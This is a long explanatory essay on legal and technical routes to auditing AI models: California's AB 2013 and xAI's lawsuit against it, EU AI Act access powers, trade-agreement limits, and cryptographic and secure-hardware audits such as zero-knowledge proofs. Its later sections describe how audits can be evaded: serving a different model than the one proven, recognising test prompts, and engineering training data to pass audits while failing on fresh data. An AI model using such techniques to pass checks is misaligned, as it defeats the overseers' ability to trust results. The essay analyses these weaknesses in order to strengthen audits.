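California's AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers of generative AI systems released in 2022 or later to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data, including where the data came from, how they processed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works. OpenAI and Anthropic have published summaries.

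xAI sued on December 29, 2025. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, it said the law "hands competitors a roadmap" for developing models like its own. It made two takings claims and a free speech claim, and also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague.

xAI's more ambitious takings claim is that AB 2013 is a *per se* taking, meaning the state is in effect seizing the property outright, so a court doesn't need to weigh the state's reasons. Courts normally find a *per se* taking when the government occupies land or leaves its owner with no economic use of it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of nobody who has won such a claim over a trade secret. The claim requires that the law demand the very information the company keeps secret. If xAI has invented a better way to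 filter data, it can disclose that it filters its data without explaining the method.

The more conventional claim is that the law interferes with xAI's property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Courts decide such claims using three factors from *Penn Central* (1978), a case about building over Grand Central Terminal.

xAI says that its choice of datasets is valuable because rivals don't know it. That may be true of the details, but it's unclear how much money the company would lose by publishing a high-level summary.

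**The character of the government's action.** States may regulate their markets in the public interest. The summaries could help researchers judge whether a model was trained on the questions used to test it, or where its biases come from. The loan team might learn that a model was trained on old lending records, which would suggest a cause for the name gap without proving it. Hattingh concedes that the benefit is less obvious than that of a food label, and that disclosure to regulators alone might provide some of it.

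**Expectations.** Nobody promised xAI secrecy, so under *Monsanto* its position resembles that of a company that submitted pesticide data before 1972. Under *Reilly* it can argue that the law has always let companies protect such information. Hattingh replies that states have required disclosures about products from pesticides to cookware for just as long, and that no tradition of secrecy covers summaries of AI training data.

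xAI launched in 2023, and California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. xAI can plausibly say that it didn't foresee the law when it chose its first datasets, but not when it collected data in 2025. California's argument that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state is also weaker for older systems, because xAI can't undo their release.

On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law. The judge found xAI unlikely to succeed on its takings claim "based on the Complaint as pled", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't described its own precisely enough to separate them from general knowledge in the field. OpenEvidence had faced a similar objection about its system prompt. The ruling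 therefore leaves largely unresolved how *Monsanto* applies to AI, and a company that described its secrets to the court under seal might do better.

According to PPC Land, xAI came closest to winning on its free speech claim. The company argued that the law forces it to speak about particular subjects and so must pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, and applied intermediate scrutiny. In a brief to the Supreme Court in another case, xAI (2026) argued that strict scrutiny is the usual test for compelled speech and that the Ninth Circuit's approach has "no limiting principle".

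xAI's appeal is before the Ninth Circuit. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports California's reply that transparency is "an important governmental interest", and the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief it filed in favor of more public transparency. xAI asked the court on November 18 to reverse the March ruling, and the court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

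The same court's November ruling on climate disclosures gives a hint of how AI disclosure laws might fare. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. If judges are more willing to let states require facts a company can look up than forecasts it has to make, AB 2013 looks fairly safe. The frontier AI laws could be more vulnerable, because assessing catastrophic risk requires forecasting. Their trade secret exemptions remove most of the takings problem but don't address a free speech claim.

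### Europe's rules on AI models

The EU gives its regulator much more access than the American states give theirs. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, much as AB 2013 requires. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also demand technical documentation that the public never sees.

Under Article 92, the Commission can also test a model if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

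Article 78 requires the authorities, and anyone else who helps apply the Act, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. It also lets authorities request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their task. Gauci argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that this limit lets companies obstruct regulators, because the Act doesn't define the phrase or set a procedure for resolving disputes. He wants companies to justify a secrecy claim within 30 days or hand over the material in a secure environment.

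His proposal is sensible, but he overstates the problem. Article 78 mainly governs how officials handle secrets they already have, and it doesn't give a company the right to withhold them. The threat of a fine also gives the company a reason to cooperate. He relies on the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, which rejected blanket secrecy. But that case was about a person's right to an explanation under data protection law, so it supports his argument only by analogy. He is right that delay could be a serious problem, since a developer can replace a model while its lawyers argue about what is strictly necessary.

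The Act classifies any system that banks use to assess people's creditworthiness as "high-risk", whatever model it runs on. National authorities can see the system's documentation and training data, and can demand its source code if testing and documents aren't enough. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation and, if that isn't enough, ask for technical tests. If the loan team had good evidence that a system treated applicants differently based on their names, it could take that evidence to one of these bodies. But the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and they wouldn't cover a public chatbot that only offers advice.

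The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives independent evaluators their clearest protection. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks, which no American state requires.

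For models that pose systemic risks, signatories generally have to arrange independent external evaluations before release. After release, they must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, its reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators for testing the model or publishing the findings, if the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

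This is close to the legal and technical safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and it is stronger on publication than OpenAI's contracts with Apollo and Transluce. But it doesn't cover everyone, because developers set the criteria for choosing evaluators and may still prefer friendly ones, and because the access is for studying systemic risks. The code requires every signatory to consider four of these risks, which involve weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An evaluator studying deception has a good claim to access under the last two. The loan team would first have to persuade a developer that its name gap was a systemic risk to fundamental rights.

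Regulators have had little chance to enforce these laws. Under the AI Act, the Commission could begin fining developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. No fine under SB 53 or the AI Act's rules for these models appears to be public.

### Source code in trade agreements

Some trade agreements restrict what a government can demand from foreign software companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to a foreign company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of selling the software. Canada therefore couldn't make OpenAI publish its source code before offering ChatGPT there.

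As an exception, the agreement lets regulators and courts require a company to hand over code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case if they protect it from unauthorized disclosure. A routine annual audit by a private firm fits that exception less clearly. The clause protects only foreign companies, so it doesn't stop Illinois from auditing American developers.

It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, since training produces them and no programmer writes them. The loan team's prompts don't require any code, so these clauses wouldn't affect its basic audit.

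### A public-interest exception or a trusted third party

In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) reject solutions like Hattingh's exception. They argue that excluding matters of public interest from trade secret protection would cause uncertainty, cover too much and still fail to inform people. They would rather involve third parties in AI transparency and have stewards act for the public.

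Hattingh deliberately leaves his exception uncertain because he thinks nobody can list in advance everything the public will need to know. In his example of the new safety test, the developer would have to decide whether readers could be reasonably informed without the idea that makes the test valuable. A cautious developer might disclose something few readers could use, while a less cautious one would redact it and wait to see if the attorney general objected.

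A third party deals with that case better. An expert who inspects the test can report that it works, or that it misses an obvious kind of deception, without revealing how to copy it. This also avoids most of the risk of a takings claim.

The Illinois law shows why a third-party auditor isn't enough on its own. The developer picks the auditor, can forbid note-taking and then redacts the report. An auditor who believes a redaction hides something important has nobody to appeal to under the law. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, by contrast, a public official decides whether a platform's secrecy claim justifies changing a request for data.

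Some facts should still go straight to the public. The 5% limit in the monitoring example is a safety promise, and the public can't hold a developer to it without seeing it. A legislature could list such facts in the statute: the thresholds a developer sets, whether the model met them, and the size of any gap between groups that an audit finds. A short list would leave much less uncertainty than a general exception. Developers would also know before they invest that these facts will be disclosed, which under *Monsanto* weakens any later claim that they expected secrecy.

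For everything else, Illinois would need only a modest amendment. The auditor could send the full report to the attorney general, who would rule on disputed redactions after hearing from the developer. State law doesn't require developers to give officials unredacted audit reports, but it already exempts any that officials hold from public records requests, which addresses the risk that a rival would request one.

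## Methods for auditing a model without exposing its secrets

An auditor under the Illinois law has to read a developer's secrets to check them. Cryptographers and hardware engineers are working on ways for an auditor to test a model without seeing its weights and, in some designs, without showing the developer the test.

### The mutual privacy problem

Auditors have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that most proposals protect the developer and neglect the auditor. They give each side a private set *P*, the information it wants to hide, and a required set *R*, the information it needs from the other side. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, a mutual privacy problem exists when both sets of demands collide:

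$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing$$

The loan team wants the model's activations, which the developer wants to keep secret. The developer also wants assurance that the auditor's prompts stay within agreed limits, and the simplest way to get it is to read them. But a developer that has read the 19,600 loan applications can correct the chatbot's answers to those and leave the rest unchanged.

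The team may need to hide its method as well. If the developer knew that the team was counting only approvals, it could equalize approvals and still suggest worse interest rates to one group. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars recognized the official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position.

Most outside evaluations run through the developer's own API, so the developer can record every question. Some developers offer not to keep the data, but the evaluator can't check that they comply. For this reason, the ARC-AGI team tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions from its reasoning benchmark and held back the fully private set.

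Audits can find less when auditors keep their methods secret from the developer. After METR's early test of an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept this but think that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits as the developer's help. That seems right for the loan audit, which is simple enough to run without the developer's advice.

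### Research interfaces

A research interface lets an auditor use selected internals of a model while the model stays on the developer's servers. Trask and colleagues propose a "flexible query API". The auditor writes the analysis code, the developer reads and approves it, and the auditor gets the output.

The loan team could submit the earlier classifier check for names, and the interface would return one accuracy figure for each layer of the chatbot. The team would never receive the weights or the raw activations, but the developer would see the applications, the code and the results.

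The developer needs to approve the auditors' code because careless or malicious code could leak the model a little at a time. But approval also lets the developer see the code in advance and block it. The developer also runs the code on its own machines, so the auditors have to trust that it used the right model and returned the real output. The secure environments under EU platform law have a similar weakness when the platform company operates them.

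A more limited interface would return only next-word probabilities, which could cut the loan audit from about 9,800 prompts per group to about 1,570. But researchers have used such probabilities to help extract the last layer of OpenAI's models. Bucknall and colleagues suggest managing the risk of extraction with a contract, and perhaps with software that detects the systematic queries such an attack needs.

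### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the operating system can't read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how it works. The hardware encrypts the protected memory and computes a short fingerprint of the loaded code, called a hash, which changes if the code does. The processor then signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer.

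*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to AI safety benchmarks. For the loan chatbot, the audit could work as follows:

1. The developer and the team agree on an audit program. The developer checks that it can't output the weights, and the team checks that it can't output the applications.
2. The program starts in the protected environment. The processor signs a report with the program's hash and a random number the team has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old report.
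3. Both sides check that the hash matches the program they approved. The developer then supplies its encrypted weights and the team its encrypted applications, along with keys that only this program receives.
4. The program runs the test and releases the two approval rates, a hash of the model, and a signature.

In principle, this approach solves both halves of the privacy problem with a small fraction of the computation a cryptographic proof requires, but early versions have been limited. In a pilot that Bucknall and colleagues describe, the evaluators could only run benchmarks, yet they still learned the model's architecture.

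Everyone also has to trust the hardware. As Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, this means trusting the chip vendor's keys and firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels (indirect leaks such as timing). Song adds that the method ties the audit to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's own white paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the protection covers.

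That exclusion is a bigger problem for audits than for ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mostly worries about hackers and prying administrators, but in an audit, the company under suspicion may own the building that houses the computer. The two sides could use a neutral data center, but the developer would then have to send its most valuable file, encrypted, to someone else's machine.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

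A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For an audit, the developer first publishes a commitment, a short string *C* computed from the weights *W* and a secret random number *r*. The string doesn't reveal the weights, but it binds the developer to them, because nobody can feasibly find different weights that produce the same string. For each application $x_i$ and answer $y_i$, the developer then proves that it knows *W* and *r* such that:

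$$C = \mathrm{Commit}(W, r) \quad\text{and}\quad y_i = f(W, x_i)$$

Here *f* is the computation the model performs. The proof system rewrites every step of *f* as an equation. Dividing 17 by 5, for instance, becomes 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, with a check that the remainder is smaller than 5. The system then encodes these equations as polynomials, because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. A check at one random point out of *p* therefore misses a false claim with a probability of at most *d*/*p*. If *d* is a billion and *p* is about $2^{124}$, this probability is negligible. Random masking prevents the values the checker sees from revealing the weights.

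*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to a model's training as well as its answers. In the paper's system, ZKAudit, the developer commits to its training data and processes the data in an order set by public random bits, so it can't plant hidden behavior by choosing the order. It proves each training step and commits to the final weights. An auditor can then send any function of the data and weights. The developer runs the function and publishes the output, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights.

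The models were tiny by current standards. One was a film recommender with about a million parameters, judging by its published dimensions, and the other was MobileNet v2, an image classifier whose standard version has about 3.5 million. Proving one training step on a single image took 48 to 328 seconds, depending on numerical precision, but checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

| Audit | Data | Cost |
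|---|---|---|
| Is an item ranked suspiciously low? (within 5 percentage points) | Film ratings | $0.42 |
| The same, within 1 percentage point | Film ratings | $10.59 |
| Copyright or demographic makeup of the training data | 1,020 flower photographs | $108 |
| How would recommendations change if the inputs had been different? | Film ratings | $8,456 |

The last audit costs so much because the developer has to train the model twice and prove both runs. The $108 figure is the most relevant to the loan team, but it comes from an experiment on flower data, which has no demographic information. The experiment therefore shows what the audit cost but provides no findings about people. This kind of audit also measures who is in the training data rather than whom the model favors.

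Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against poisoned training data. The developer also sees the audit function, so the auditor has no privacy.

### Proofs for large language models

Until recently, these proofs were impractically slow for language models. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds for the commitment.

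Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for any one token. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, so a 1,024-token request takes roughly nine seconds of computing. The overhead is still large, at 72 to 94 times the computing needed to run the same model normally.

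A second system from the same month handles much longer requests but doesn't hide the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes proving a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6 cents. These proofs lack the masking that would make them zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them. The loan audit would use 19,600, at one proof per application. Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public.

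Other researchers save time by giving up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that commits to a model's computation in 5.8 milliseconds, but each of its proofs discloses some of the weights. By comparison, zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference with a 7-billion-parameter model.

FlashProve and Sable both have to replace the model's usual floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding varies with the hardware and the batch. This produces a slightly different model, and an auditor looking for a two-point gap has to account for the difference. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top choice for the next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

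### The loan audit with proofs

Suppose the chatbot's developer uses FlashProve, performance matches the published figures, and each application takes 1,024 tokens and gets a one-word answer.

**Committing.** The developer publishes its commitment. This takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, of which the team needs 19,600.

The team writes new applications and publishes a hash of them, together with its plan for analyzing the answers, before sending the applications to the developer. The developer can no longer adjust the committed model to suit the test, and the team can't quietly drop applications that spoil its result.

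Generating proofs for the audit's roughly 20 million tokens takes about 51 hours on one H100 GPU, which costs about $150 at an assumed $3 an hour. The proofs take up 368 gigabytes.

Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one. The team should therefore run 24 checks at a time, one per thread. All the checks would then take about 5 hours if they don't slow each other down, instead of 93 hours one after another.

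Suppose the chatbot approves 4,900 of 9,800 applications in one group and 4,508 of 9,800 in the other. The team publishes a gap of 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, along with the applications, answers and proofs. Anyone can check the result without the weights or the developer's help. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed packaging benchmark and bias results similarly.

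The published gap still differs from the one customers experience. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token, the one the model ranks highest, whereas chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the approval probabilities in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example. If the groups average 50% and 48%, customers experience a two-point gap. But "approve" will be the top-ranked answer for 50% of one group and 46% of the other, so the proof would be valid but the published gap would be four points, twice what customers experience.

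The developer has now seen the applications, so the team needs new ones for the next version of the model. Encryption that lets a server compute on a question without reading it could avoid this. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have applied such methods to language models, but the methods add significant overhead.

### What a valid proof leaves open

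A developer could use one model to prove its answers to the auditor and serve customers a different one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the standard remedy with the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve claims. Each customer's decision comes with a proof that the certified model made it.

Spot checks would take less computation than proving every reply. If the developer used a cheaper model for 10% of replies, customers who demanded proof of 50 random replies would have a 99.5% chance of catching the substitution, assuming the cheaper model's replies always fail the check. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends sampling for high-volume services and full zero-knowledge proofs for on-demand audits.

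Spot checks work badly if the developer serves the floating-point model but proves answers from the whole-number one. The two models disagree at 6.8% of positions, so if the positions are treated as independent, a 100-token reply would match exactly less than 0.1% of the time. FlashProve has an optional check for whole replies, but it uses a looser criterion.

Song tries to prove what the provider runs, including its hidden prompts, by checking random pieces of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. A proof took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The default settings tolerate violations in just under half of a response's tokens. This can catch a provider that swaps in a cheap model, but the loan team cares about one word, and a developer could change "approve" to "deny" in a long reply and stay far below the limit.

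Passing a test is also weak evidence of how a model handles questions outside it. Luck and colleagues built models that scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data of the same kind. They engineered the training data after seeing the test, without breaking any cryptography, and standard statistical comparisons of the two datasets didn't detect the manipulation. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they reviewed were at least partly vulnerable. They propose using test data that is independent of the model and its training data, which is why the loan team writes new applications and waits for the commitment.

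Fresh data can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. A team that varies only names will miss a bias against certain postcodes, and auditors can't use a program that both sides approved in advance to follow up on an unexpected result. Auditors working on site at OpenAI or Anthropic can at least ask for another log.

Side channels can expose the developer's secrets even if the mathematics is sound. Song shows that if a provider sometimes can't produce a proof because of a rounding problem, the failures leak information about the model's hidden activations. Software errors are another risk. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic doesn't promise that FlashProve's paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match. The program that creates the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there mainly threatens the developer, because that program does the masking.

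The result of an audit can itself be a trade secret. If an auditor asks what share of the training data came from a particular supplier, the proof reveals only the answer, but a rival would want that answer. Answers that are harmless separately can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose an audit finds that 412 of 1,000 training records have some trait, and a second audit of the same records with one removed finds 411 of 999. Anyone who compares the results knows that the removed record had the trait. Someone still has to decide which questions an auditor may ask, because cryptography can't settle that.

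### Institutes and clearinghouses

The alternative is an intermediary that both sides trust with their secrets. The table compares this with the technical methods.

| | Who sees the weights | Who sees the test questions | What readers must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Developer | Developer and auditor | The developer |
| Secure hardware | Developer | Auditor | The chip maker, and whoever holds the machine |
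| Zero-knowledge proof | Developer | Developer and auditor | The proof system and the code that checks it |
| Intermediary | Developer and intermediary | Auditor and intermediary | The intermediary |

An intermediary can investigate freely and use judgment about what to publish. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that one is often available, because it would need rare expertise and strong security, and both sides would have to accept it. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation.

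Government institutes are the obvious candidates to run these audits. The US standards agency NIST is launching a program that tests volunteered models in an isolated environment, on data their developers haven't seen. This protects the test questions well, but the first three tasks are about image analysis. Britain's AI Security Institute has the technical staff for a loan audit but probably not the mandate, because the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias when it gave it that name in February 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

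A government can also stop an institute from publishing. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation received such an order after releasing more than forty evaluations. The report is thinly sourced, but any office that answers to politicians faces this risk.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 28, 2026) proposes a federal body to oversee private auditors, who would conduct the audits. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. In Illinois, by contrast, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer.

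Assigning auditors neutrally would fix that incentive, and pooled fees could support new auditing firms. But a developer that expects a bad report can stay out, so the scheme needs a law or large customers to make membership worthwhile. Accreditation also can't stop a leak or show that customers get the model the auditor tested.

The memo's case for private auditors rests partly on the claim that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. But the proposed clearinghouse would also be federal, and an administration that wanted gentler audits could pressure whoever accredits and assigns the auditors.

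An accredited auditor could still use the technical tools. An auditor sent by the clearinghouse to investigate the loan chatbot could read the weights and the internal bias tests, follow up on anything odd, and include the developer's commitment in the report. A bank that later bought the chatbot could demand proofs for a few randomly chosen loan decisions to check that it was getting the model the auditor had examined.
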